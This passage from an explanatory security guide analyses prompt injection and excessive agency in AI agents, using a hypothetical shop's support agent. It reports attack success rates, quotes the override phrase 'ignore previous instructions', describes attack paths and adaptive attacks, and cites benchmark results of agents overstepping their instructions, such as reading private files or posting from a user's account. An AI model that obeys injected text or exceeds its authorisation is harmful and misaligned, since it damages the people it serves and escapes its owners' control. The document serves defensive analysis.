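The shop could also try to prevent bad requests by choosing a model that rarely obeys strangers or exceeds its instructions. AI companies made real progress on this in 2026. Their work lowers the rate of bad requests, and for some kinds of error it is the main protection available. But it can't supply facts missing from the model's context, such as who really wrote a document.

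### Training, instruction levels and detectors

OpenAI trains its models to resist an automated attacker called GPT-Red while still completing legitimate tasks, because an agent that distrusted every document would be useless. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the company developed GPT-Red through self-play, in which a model improves by competing against other models or copies of itself.

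An automated attacker can find weaknesses that people miss. OpenAI compared an automated attacker, GPT-Red, with human attackers on a set of indirect injection scenarios against an older model, GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, while the humans found one in only 13% of them. A model's injection rate therefore depends heavily on the attacker.

Companies also train models to rank instructions by their source. In this instruction hierarchy, the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and text in a document or tool result has no authority over the agent. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) lists several related methods. StruQ separates instructions from data with structured queries, spotlighting marks untrusted passages, and SecAlign trains the model to prefer the safe response. Spotlighting's marks are themselves text, but David C notes that Microsoft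 found they make injection harder.

Detectors try to catch hostile text before the model acts on it. A filter for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is weak, because an attacker can keep rewording the attack. VentureBeat reports that broader safeguards reduced the share of successful attack attempts from 31.5% to 0.5% in Anthropic's tests of a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8.

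Unlike limits on credentials, these measures apply to all of an agent's tools at once, and nobody has to list in advance what the agent may do. They also reduce the number of bad requests that reach a human reviewer, who may stop reading carefully if there are too many.

### Current injection rates

Published attack success rates for recent models range from 0% to 91.4%. Much of the spread comes from differences between the tests, including the strength of the attacker and the number of attempts.

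OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra also resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. OpenAI retired two older injection tests because recent models had become too good at them. The new test uses GPT-Red, and OpenAI trained Astra with the same approach, so an attacker built differently might do better.

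Other models in the same family are weaker. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) takes that figure from a document OpenAI published on 7 October. GPT-6 Sol failed 2.87% of the time, almost 14 times as often as Astra, so a company that switched its agent from Astra to GPT-6 Sol would lose most of the improvement.

OpenAI averages these rates over individual queries. TechRepublic points out that the earlier figures measure successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach. OpenAI uses a stricter measure for some of its jailbreak tests, in which users try to talk the model into giving harmful help. Under that measure, the model passes only if it resists every attempt the attacker is allowed.

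Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, improved on its predecessor most in injection resistance among the areas covered by its agent safety tests. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5's browser agent in 129 scenarios. In a general injection test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The browser test included too few scenarios to establish that the attack success rate is very low. If attacks could succeed in 2.3% of such scenarios, a sample of 129 would still contain no successes about one time in twenty.

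PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* compares models from many companies on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor, a security company, adds attacks to these tasks, based on methods its researchers have found in real products. Its results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 are much worse than the developers' own results.

| Model | Tester | Type of test | Attacks that succeeded |
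|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | GPT-Red attacks, average per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | Indirect attacks | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Browser attacks, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | Mixed attacks, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | PromptArmor | Attacks on office tasks, five runs | 2.4% (± 2.2) |
| GPT-6 Astra | PromptArmor | Attacks on office tasks, five runs | 7.6% (± 3.8) |
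| Claude Opus 5 | PromptArmor | Attacks on office tasks, five runs | 10.0% (± 4.2) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | PromptArmor | Attacks on office tasks, five runs | 10.0% (± 4.2) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | PromptArmor | Attacks on office tasks, five runs | 50.0% (± 7.1) |

For Astra, PromptArmor's rate is 36 times OpenAI's. The rate depends on the attacker and the task, so neither figure is the one true rate. Both testers also have an interest in the result, since OpenAI sells the model and PromptArmor sells security services and advertises its attacks as the most successful available. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, and those for Astra and Fable 5.2 overlap so much that the test doesn't show which is safer. A buyer's choice of model still matters, because 91.4% of the attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5, at the bottom of the list.

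PromptArmor also tests every model on prepared cases. A real attacker can study one target and tailor attacks to it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt warn that such adaptive attacks can defeat defences that did well in earlier tests.

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, March 2026) found much higher rates, with attacks succeeding in 84.80% of cases on average. The researchers connected agents to ten real MCP servers with 122 tools for managing cloud systems, databases and personal data. They generated 100 ordinary tasks and 50 malicious requests, gave each malicious request a plausible justification, and inserted five of them, one at a time, into each task.

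That figure comes from tests of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 without any added defences, and all four models now have successors. The findings about how agents work may stay relevant for longer. Attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when an agent chose each step after seeing the previous result, and 79.05% of the time when it wrote a complete plan first. Planning reduced the rate for GPT-5 from 90.2% to 71.2%, but DeepSeek-V3 did slightly worse with a plan. The models were also more likely to ask for confirmation before destroying data than before doing something that looked minor, such as mislabelling an unfinished task. An attacker could exploit this by requesting harmful actions that look like routine office work.

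### From one attempt to many

An attacker who can send the shop one ticket can send more. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to OpenAI's rates for its two GPT-6 models.

| Attempts | At 0.21% per attempt | At 2.87% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 25.3% |
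| 100 | 19.0% | 94.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.8% | Almost 100% |

Better training would give the shop far more time to notice an attack. By the same formula, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 18 attempts at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.77%, and after about 330 at Astra's rate. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack and the failed calls may reveal it early. The shop loses much of this advantage if its web form accepts unlimited tickets and nobody reads the logs.

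Real attempts are seldom independent, however. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026 and reported by VentureBeat, a single attempt against an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success rose to only 78.6% after 200 attempts, whereas it would have reached 99% by the 24th if the attempts had been independent. With safeguards, it was 57.1% after 200 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

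The likely reason is that an average hides differences between cases. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time. This could mean each attempt has a 2% chance of success in every scenario, in which case at least one of 100 attempts would succeed in about 87% of scenarios. It could also mean the attack always works in 2% of scenarios and never works in the rest, in which case 100 attempts would still succeed in only 2% of scenarios. The rate for a single attempt is the same either way, so a buyer needs to know how the success rate grows with the number of attempts.

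The formula can also understate the danger. It assumes that the hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first, but an attacker who learns from each refusal will improve. Once an attack works, the attacker can reuse it on other companies that run the same model. Their losses would then cluster in time, unlike losses from independent failures.

### Overstepping without an attacker

Injection tests can't measure how often an agent exceeds its instructions when nobody is attacking it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, a benchmark built to measure this. The paper's opening example closely resembles what happened to Yue, except that the agent deletes only unimportant mail, so a test that looked for damage would record no problem.

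The researchers collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and used them to build 286 tasks in ten areas of work and personal life. Each task has what they call an authorization contract, which consists of the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and specific actions that would go beyond what the user asked for. In one task, the user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult an online forum. The agent may read the forum, but posting there from the user's account would exceed the instruction, even if the agent then finds the right answer.

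They ran every task with four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3), at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses. That made 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Another model judged each run, and a person who checked 100 of the judgments agreed with 97% of those about overstepping.

Agents took a forbidden action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 at high effort, both in OpenAI's harness. The harness also affected the rate. Across both effort levels, GPT-5.6 Sol took a forbidden action in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

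Of the completed runs, 19.1% also included a forbidden action, so finishing the task did not show that an agent had behaved well. Some agents took forbidden actions without finishing. In one run, a user asked for the current quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash listed the computer's running processes, searched folders outside the workspace and read a private finance file, then ran out of steps.

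The overall rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high reasoning effort (19.1%). Rates for individual configurations rose or fell by up to 5.9 percentage points, but none of these changes was statistically significant. This is evidence against the idea that an agent would notice the limits of its instructions if it reasoned for longer.

The most surprising result is that agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure than under attack. The researchers built 87 pairs of tasks, with a malicious injection in one version and an ordinary pressure from normal work in the other. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with the injection and 23.5% with the ordinary pressure, and all four models showed the same pattern. A plausible explanation is that companies have trained their models heavily against text that looks like an attack, and much less against ordinary reasons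 to do a little too much. The injections were prepared in advance, though, so the result doesn't show that everyday pressure is more dangerous than an attacker who adapts.

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. This association may not be causal, since agents may ask more often in tasks where the limits are easier to recognise. The simulated user also always refused a forbidden proposal, so asking was safer in the test than it would be with a busy person who approves without reading. Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the user in 45.6% of runs, more than any other model, but still overstepped in 25.1% of the paired tasks with ordinary pressure.

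Zhang and colleagues did not use access controls to block any of the forbidden actions, because they wanted to measure what agents do when nothing stops them. The 19.2% is therefore a rate of bad requests, and the harm in a real system would depend on how many of those requests other safeguards blocked.

The rate also depends on the choice of tasks. The researchers built the tasks from known failures and put pressure on the agent in each, so the paper goes too far in suggesting that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its instructions in one of them. The rate in ordinary use may be much lower. On the other hand, the researchers counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance. The tasks also had a five-minute limit, so they would probably not have caught a failure like Yue's, where an instruction seems to have disappeared during a long session.

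### The same text from two authors

Better training could lower all of these rates. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt argue that it can't produce a guarantee, however good the model becomes, because two situations can look identical to the model and still require different decisions.

Suppose a document in the shop's document store contains the sentence "Orders delayed by the March strike qualify for a full refund." A customer whose order was delayed asks for a refund, and the model requests one. In one case, the shop's manager wrote the document and had the authority to set that policy. In the other, a supplier without that authority wrote exactly the same words. Everything in the model's context, including the customer's ticket, is identical in both cases.

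A filter, a second model or the first model's own judgment could serve as a defence, deciding whether the refund may go ahead using only the text and the customer's request. If the defence is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same decision, it must decide both cases alike. It therefore either allows a refund that the supplier had no right to bring about or blocks one that the manager had authorised. A defence that chose at random would have the same problem, because its chance of allowing the refund would be the same in both cases.

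The proposition is slightly too strong as worded. It states that no such defence can guarantee that an unauthorised action never goes ahead, but a defence that refuses everything can guarantee this. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt discuss this defence themselves and note that it completes no tasks. Their proof shows that a defence limited to the text and the request can't both block every unauthorised action and allow every authorised one.

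The two cases look the same because the model isn't shown who wrote each document. The harness could add the author's name, but an attacker may be able to type the manager's name into the text, and the model may overlook a genuine label. A dependable solution needs a record of authorship that outsiders can't forge and a check outside the model that acts on it. Conflux, the system Buckley and Schroeder de Witt propose, uses such records to allow an action only if everyone who influenced it is permitted to take it.

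Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They consider systems that put trusted instructions and untrusted text into one stream and tell them apart by content alone. Their theorem states that some hostile text will always have a non-zero probability of passing as an instruction. This is weaker than it sounds, because a failure rate of one in a trillion is also non-zero. The proof is only a sketch, and it assumes much of its conclusion by assuming that an attacker can always find text that crosses a learned boundary. The argument from identical texts is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the attacker's skill or the model's mistakes.

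Neither argument shows how often the problem arises. Many attacks are easy to recognise. For example, nobody at the shop would write a product document that asks for other customers' addresses, and a good model can learn to refuse such a request whoever wrote it. Attacks are harder to recognise when they ask for something the shop sometimes does want, and a careful attacker will look for requests of this kind. The email in EchoLeak came close to this, because it read like ordinary instructions to an employee.

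### What permissions leave open

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also prove a corresponding limit on what access rules can do without a model. Suppose the shop lets customers cancel an order or change its delivery address. One customer has moved house and another no longer wants the goods. Both have the same list of permitted actions, so a program that consulted only that list would have to refuse both customers or guess which action each wanted. The difference is in what each customer wrote, and somebody or something has to interpret it.

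Stricter permissions don't close this gap. They could have prevented the deletions in Yue's inbox, but they would also have blocked the clean-up she meant to approve later.

Work on the model can therefore reduce some mistakes that access control cannot prevent. For example, an agent that cancels the order of the customer who has moved house makes a mistake that every permission allows, but a model that reads more carefully would make it less often. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt conclude that a useful defence needs rules outside the model to determine which actions are admissible, and the model to choose among them. They leave open whether every good defence can be divided so neatly.

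### The NCSC's view and the falling rates

In December 2025, David C contrasted databases with language models, which he called "inherently confusable". SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database through an ordinary web form, peaked around 2010 and is now rare because developers learned to pass outside text separately from commands. He thinks there is a good chance that language models will never have an equivalent fix, and fears a similar wave of breaches if companies build models into their products without allowing for this. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted the same month that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

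The rates have fallen a great deal since then. The results for Astra and Opus 5 show that models can become much harder to confuse, which is consistent with David C's view that they are "inherently confusable". He recommended several ways of making injection harder and expected them to work, but he says they leave a remaining risk that organisations have to manage. He also advises buyers to be wary of any product claimed to stop injection entirely.

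Security has always relied on probabilities, but the risk of injection is not yet as negligible as the risk that an attacker guesses an encryption key at the first attempt. The chance of guessing a well-made key is tiny and known, and a cleverer guesser does no better. Injection rates are much higher and vary widely. Against GPT-5.1, a better attacker raised the share of successful scenarios from 13% to 84%, and Astra's failure rate differs 36-fold between two testers. If injection rates keep falling, the remaining risk might one day be small enough to ignore.

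How much the remaining risk matters depends on what a successful attack can do. If the shop received 10,000 hostile tickets and 0.21% of them worked, 21 would succeed. If each could obtain at most a £50 refund, the shop would lose at most £1,050 and might reasonably accept that. But if a ticket could make the agent email the whole customer list to a stranger, even one success would be unacceptable.

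## Mapping what an agent can reach and how much damage it can complete

To find out how much harm a successful attack could do, an analyst traces how text gets into the agent and what the agent can then change. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, similarly advises developers to limit what the model's output can reach.

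### From the task to the boundary

OpenAI advises security teams to trace each path from untrusted text to a requested action, then identify the independent boundary that limits the action's effect. This takes five steps.

1. State the task that the agent's owner has authorised.
2. List every input that can influence the agent.
3. List the agent's credentials, its tools and the destinations it can send data to.
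4. Follow each path from low-trust text, whose author has little or no right to direct the agent, to a consequential effect.
5. Name the independent boundary on that path, or record that there is none.

For the shop's support agent, the task might be to answer customers' questions about their own orders and to refund orders that the returns policy covers. The analyst can then compare each tool with this task. For example, the email tool can write to any address, but the task only requires replies to the customer who wrote in.

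The inputs include tickets, product documents, tool descriptions, error messages and anything the agent has saved from earlier work. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a study of agents caught in endless loops, assumes that an outsider can influence error conditions as well as documents. An attack can also persist in saved notes. Willison (2025), in *An Introduction to Google’s Approach to AI Agent Security*, quotes a warning from the Google researchers Díaz, Kern and Olive that an agent may store a malicious document's instruction as a "fact", which then influences later, unrelated work. If the shop's agent kept notes on each customer, one ticket could affect every later conversation that used those notes.

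For each credential, such as the shop's payment key, OpenAI suggests asking what a thief could do with it. The list of destinations should include any address in the agent's answer that a browser will load, because data left that way in EchoLeak.

*AgentXploit* (2026), a paper on automated attack testing, defines an attack path as a feasible chain from a value the attacker controls to a sensitive operation, such as changing a file or running a command. Access to the source code helps an auditor find candidate paths, but the auditor also needs to run the agent in a controlled environment to check whether an attacker could use them. Because the definition starts with an attacker, it leaves out cases like Yue's deleted emails, so the shop should also trace paths from its own instructions.

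Four of the shop's paths might look like this, assuming that the payment provider won't refund more than an order cost.

| Source of the text | What the agent could do | Independent boundary |
|---|---|---|
| A ticket asking about someone else's order | Look up the order and email the address to the sender | None |
| A ticket demanding a refund | Refund an order that the policy doesn't cover | The order's price |
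| A supplier's document with a false returns rule | Refund every customer who asks | The price of each order, but no limit on the number of orders |
| A customer's delivery note containing instructions | Email the warehouse from the support address | Whatever the warehouse staff check |

The warehouse staff are a weak boundary. An employee who acts on any message from the support address isn't making an independent decision.

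OpenAI recommends testing with harmful instructions hidden in otherwise useful text, and tracing the result through to the affected system. A test of the first path would therefore end by checking the shop's outgoing mail, because the agent could send an email and still refuse in its final answer.

### Delegation and provenance

Each path combines a flow of authority with a flow of information, which Surapani and colleagues record in separate graphs. The delegation graph shows who holds authority and who passed it to whom, from the user to the services that carry out requests. The provenance graph shows where information came from and where it can flow.

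In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text requesting a payment. The agent hands the request to a finance sub-agent but doesn't mention that the user authorised only reading. The sub-agent has a valid payment credential, so the payment goes through.

The delegation graph has a path from the user through both agents to the payment service, and the provenance graph has a path from the stranger's email through both agents to the same payment. The attack needs both paths. Without a payment credential anywhere in the chain, the email could at worst have produced a false summary. If the stranger's text had never reached the finance sub-agent, the credential would have been available only to people entitled to use it.

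A mistake can cause damage through the path in the delegation graph alone. For example, the finance sub-agent might pay the wrong invoice because the user's request was ambiguous, without any influence from a stranger. An analyst who marks only the places where both graphs meet will find where an attacker could get in but may miss where an accident could happen.

Many companies would struggle to draw even the delegation graph. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. They recommend an inventory that records, for each agent, the tools it can call, the data sources that can influence it, the sub-agents it can create and the person or organisation accountable for it. This inventory contains the starting points for both graphs.

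### Tools in combination

A company that reviews tools one at a time can approve them all and still end up with a dangerous agent, because the three capabilities in Willison's "lethal trifecta" can each come from a different tool. The three are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send data outside. An attacker can use the untrusted content to instruct the agent to send them the private data.

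In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) is particularly concerned about people who assemble their own agents from MCP tools. When a single product contains all three capabilities, its vendor can usually block the route by which data leaves. When a user combines tools from three different makers, none of the makers can fix the result. A single integration can also supply all three capabilities. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can file, as well as private code repositories, and it could create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private material.

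Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties within one session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three in the same session should not run autonomously and needs, at a minimum, a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta borrowed the form of the rule from Google's Chromium browser project. According to Willison (2025), the project's 2019 guideline in *Chromium Docs* is that programmers should combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

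Meta illustrates the rule with a hypothetical Email-Bot that manages a user's inbox. A spam email instructs the bot to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The theft fails if the bot reads mail only from trusted senders, if it has no access to real data, or if a person checks every draft addressed to an untrusted recipient. The developer can therefore remove whichever of the three properties users will miss least.

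None of the shop's tools has all three properties, but the agent does.

| Tool | Untrustworthy input | Sensitive data or systems | Changes state or communicates externally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read ticket | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search documents | Yes, from suppliers | No | No |
| Look up order | Yes, in delivery notes | Yes | No |
| Issue refund | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send email | No | Arguably, because staff trust the address | Yes |

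An agent can also change which properties it has during a session. In Meta's example, it first browses the internet without access to internal systems, then permanently disables outside communication before accessing internal systems. The change must be permanent because the web pages it read are still in its context, so restoring communication would give it all three properties at once.

The argument for a rule of this kind is that the alternatives have performed badly. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) discusses an October 2025 study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who attacked 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaks. They adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the defences' developers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Willison considers Meta's rule the best practical advice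 available while no reliable defence exists.

### Harm that the two rules miss

The lethal trifecta covers only data theft. If the shop removed the order lookup and the email tool, the agent could still read tickets and issue refunds. It would have no obvious way to send private data out, but an attacker could still use a hostile ticket to drain the refund account. An attacker could also make an agent delete a company's files without any data leaving the company. Meta's rule covers both cases because it includes changes of state.

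Willison welcomed that addition but objected to Meta's original diagram, which marked the combination of untrustworthy input and the ability to change state as "safe". He argued that this pair could cause harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers every sensitive system, not just private data, so an agent without it may write only to systems that don't matter to its user's security, such as an isolated test environment. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

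Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but it leaves a difficult judgment to the developer. The shop might well classify its ticket system as harmless until someone discovers what other programs do with its tickets.

Meta also warns that the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. In one of its examples, the rule permits an internal coding agent to change production systems as long as it reads only material from trusted authors. A badly chosen command from that agent could still delete a production database. Yue's agent had all three properties, because strangers can write to any inbox, but no stranger's text caused the deletions.

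Combining tools can also reveal information that no single tool holds. Surapani and colleagues describe a personal assistant that could combine calendar, location, email and contact data to infer a relationship that none of these sources disclosed. The assistant might then reveal the inference to its own user, with no outsider involved. Database researchers have long known a similar problem, in which a series of permitted statistical queries together expose one person's record. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism, among ten families of security mechanism, that limits an agent's total use of information to what the original task needs. For now, an analyst who finds such a combination of tools may have to write "none" in the boundary column.

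### Functionality, permissions and autonomy

When a path has no adequate boundary, the next step is to find which part of the agent's set-up gives it too much authority. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as a vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever caused the model to go wrong. It lists three causes, which often occur together.

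| Cause | OWASP's example | The shop's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive functionality: the tools do more than the task needs | A tool for reading documents can also modify and delete them | The email tool accepts any recipient |
| Excessive permissions: the credentials allow more than the task needs | A tool for reading data uses a database account that can also change and delete records | The order account can read every customer's record |
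| Excessive autonomy: high-impact actions go ahead without an independent check | A tool deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation | Refunds run as soon as the model requests them |

OWASP applies the split to an assistant that summarises a user's mail. The developer chose a plugin that can also send messages, so a malicious email can make the assistant forward private mail to an attacker. The developer could use a plugin that only reads mail, connect to the mail service with a read-only credential, or make the user review each message and press "send".

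A plugin with no "send" function, a read-only credential, and a manual check by the user would each stop the attack as described, but they fail under different conditions. If an attacker takes over the plugin, the missing function no longer offers protection, but the read-only credential still prevents the plugin from sending mail. The manual check works only if the user keeps reading the messages.

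Excessive agency rose from sixth place in OWASP's 2025 list to third in the August 2026 edition. OWASP (2026) reports testing its experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents. In the same announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity says the experts and the incident data agreed most clearly on excessive agency. Zenity sells protection for agents, so it benefits from that conclusion.

Prompt injection remained in first place, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident numbers alone. OWASP attributes this to security teams defending against injection so heavily that few clean examples reach public databases. That is plausible, but the numbers would also be low if successful injections were rare, or if victims recorded what an agent did without discovering why.

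### Three measures of damage

OpenAI proposes three measures for comparing agents.

- The **reachable surface** is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach.
- The **effective blast radius** is the harm still possible after counting all enforced controls.
- The **maximum completed effect** is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

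OpenAI's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. It can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders, so its reachable surface is large. If the company requires a person to approve every outgoing message, the reachable surface stays the same, because the agent can still read every record and address a draft to anyone. The maximum completed effect may shrink a lot, since the worst the agent can finish alone might be a misleading draft. The effective blast radius shrinks less, because a hurried reviewer could approve a draft that contains another customer's details.

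The approval helps only with the route it covers. OpenAI warns that approval doesn't undo the fact that an agent has read a sensitive record, or prevent disclosure by another permitted path. If the company's software also loads images from addresses in the agent's drafts, the agent can disclose the records before the reviewer decides, so disclosure is again its maximum completed effect.

Other writers use "blast radius" differently. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agent systems, describes methods that define it as every resource a program can access in a graph of permissions. This definition is closer to OpenAI's reachable surface, and the result wouldn't change if the shop limited refunds. A buyer comparing two vendors' blast radiuses should therefore check what each vendor counted.

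OpenAI gives no formula or unit for its measures, so two teams could rate the same agent differently. Surapani and colleagues note that the field has no standard benchmark for scoring defences by how much authority an injected instruction can reach. Published tests, such as those behind the injection rates for Astra and Opus 5, mostly measure how often the model follows such instructions.

### The refund calculation

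Where the harm is money, the shop can calculate a limit. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the refund tool accepts up to $200 per request, the agent can issue 30 refunds a minute, and someone notices and stops it after 20 minutes. The most it can refund is:

$200 × 30 × 20 = $120,000

The total is the maximum amount per action multiplied by the number of actions per minute and the number of minutes until the agent stops. If an independent boundary caps total refunds, the maximum loss is the smaller of that cap and the product. With a cap of $2,000, the agent reaches the maximum loss after ten full refunds, which take 20 seconds.

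| Change to the original set-up | Most the agent could refund |
|---|---|
| None | $120,000 |
| Each refund limited to $50 | $30,000 |
| Three refunds a minute | $12,000 |
| Someone stops the agent after 5 minutes | $30,000 |
| Nobody notices for 60 hours, over a weekend | $21,600,000 |
| Total refunds capped at $2,000 | $2,000 |

The weekend figure shows how much the original $120,000 depends on a person reacting within 20 minutes, although the shop would run out of money or refundable orders before losses got that high. The cap doesn't depend on anyone's attention. OWASP lists rate limits among the measures that reduce the damage from excessive agency but don't prevent it. Rate limits give people more time to notice a problem, so they help only if someone is watching.

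The agent could keep acting at a high rate even without a determined attacker. *When Agents Do Not Stop* describes agents that keep repeating actions with lasting effects because limits on retries, iterations or running time are missing or cover only part of the loop. An ordinary ticket that triggers such a loop might do as much damage as a carefully written attack.

The cap's scope matters as much as its size. If the $2,000 applied to each conversation, an attacker could reach $120,000 again by submitting 60 tickets. If it reset every midnight, the shop could lose another $2,000 for each day nobody noticed. The cap limits the loss to $2,000 only if it covers every refund made with the agent's key until a person reviews them, and if the software that enforces it is outside the model's control.

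### A path missing from the permission list

The shop might conclude that its agent can lose no more than $2,000. That conclusion holds for refunds only.

Suppose the shop adds a sixth tool, which changes a ticket's status. One status is "replacement approved", which until now only employees have used. Every night, a warehouse program finds tickets with that status and ships replacements. The agent has no access to the warehouse, and its new permission is listed as "update tickets". But if a customer's message leads the model to select that status, the warehouse program will ship the goods that night.

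If the program handles up to 100 tickets a night and each replacement is worth up to $400, the shop could lose up to $40,000 by morning. These numbers are also illustrative. The cap on refunds doesn't limit this loss because the payment provider never receives a request.

In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the agent has the authority to dispatch goods but not the permission. The delegation graph alone wouldn't show this, because nobody passed the warehouse's authority to the agent. The provenance graph shows the connection: information flows from the customer's message to the model, then to the ticket's status, then to the warehouse program. That program then uses its own authority on behalf of a customer, as Tymshare's compiler did for its user.

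To find such paths, the analyst has to look beyond the agent's own tools. For every record the agent can write, the shop needs to know which programs and people read it and what they do when it changes. Someone in another department may know, or the answer may be in a script written years before the agent existed. Clinton's team at Anthropic saw the same structure when one agent used Slack to ask another to write code.

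OpenAI recommends testing capabilities in combination for this reason. Its examples include a command shell paired with unrestricted outgoing traffic, which can bypass higher-level controls. For instance, blocking an agent's email tool does little if the agent can send the same data with a shell command.

### Effects that money does not measure

A cap works well for refunds because it limits the total loss, and the shop can replace the money. It works less well for disclosure. The shop's agent could send out 600 customers' addresses in 20 minutes, at 30 a minute. The shop could limit it to ten, but one of those ten customers might be hiding from a violent former partner. Keeping the other 590 addresses private doesn't reduce the harm to that person, and the shop can't make the recipient forget the address.

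Such a disclosure can happen without an attacker. Díaz, Kern and Olive, whom Willison quotes, give the example of a user who asks an agent to "email Mike about the project update". If the agent picks the wrong Mike, it sends him confidential information.

Some effects are much more serious than their price suggests. The subscription that OpenAI's invoice agent tried to renew might cost very little, but renewing it would bind the company to a contract.

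The damage also depends on how quickly someone notices it. The shop will probably find a wrong refund when it reconciles its accounts, but secret copying of outgoing email, as in the postmark-mcp case, can continue for much longer. In its guide, OpenAI asks teams to identify outcomes that are irreversible, costly, regulated or hard to detect afterwards.

There is no sound way to add all of these effects to the $120,000. The shop can instead describe each one by how many people it would affect, whether anyone could undo it, and how soon someone would notice. Someone accountable for the agent then has to decide which effects are tolerable. With the refund cap in place, the most harmful action the support agent can complete may now be sending an email with a customer's address in it, rather than issuing a refund.

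### How the map goes out of date

An agent's authority can grow without any change to its own code. OpenAI gives the example of a connector that can only read data when a company approves it, but can also write data after an update. Surapani and colleagues call this tool-set drift, a term that also covers changes to a tool's description. They cite a study that counted 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, or about 11,000 a month, and found that a growing share of them act on other systems.

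Both sources recommend a new review when an agent gains a tool or an existing tool changes meaningfully. OpenAI also recommends one when the agent gets new data access, greater autonomy or a new execution environment, and advises keeping a newly added action unavailable until its owner has reviewed it. A company can follow that advice only if it learns about an update before the agent can use it, and the users of postmark-mcp did not.

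These triggers all concern the agent, so they miss changes elsewhere that expand its authority. In the warehouse example, the shop could have approved the ticket tool a year before anyone wrote the program that dispatches replacements. The new program would have expanded the agent's authority even though the agent, its tools and its credentials had not changed. To catch this, the shop would need to review programs that read anything the agent can write, and the developers of those programs would have to know that an agent was writing it.

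A new model doesn't add paths to the map, but it may start using ones that the old model ignored, as Clinton's incident agent did. An analyst who had recorded every possible path would only have to reconsider how likely each one was, instead of revisiting the paths left off because the agent had never taken them.

Finally, the map can't include agents that the company doesn't know about. Surapani and colleagues call these shadow agents, which may run on an employee's own access or on a shared key, so other systems receive only an ordinary credential. They warn that burdensome registration encourages people to create agents in secret. A company that demands a complete map before anyone may try an agent could therefore end up mapping only the agents it has approved.

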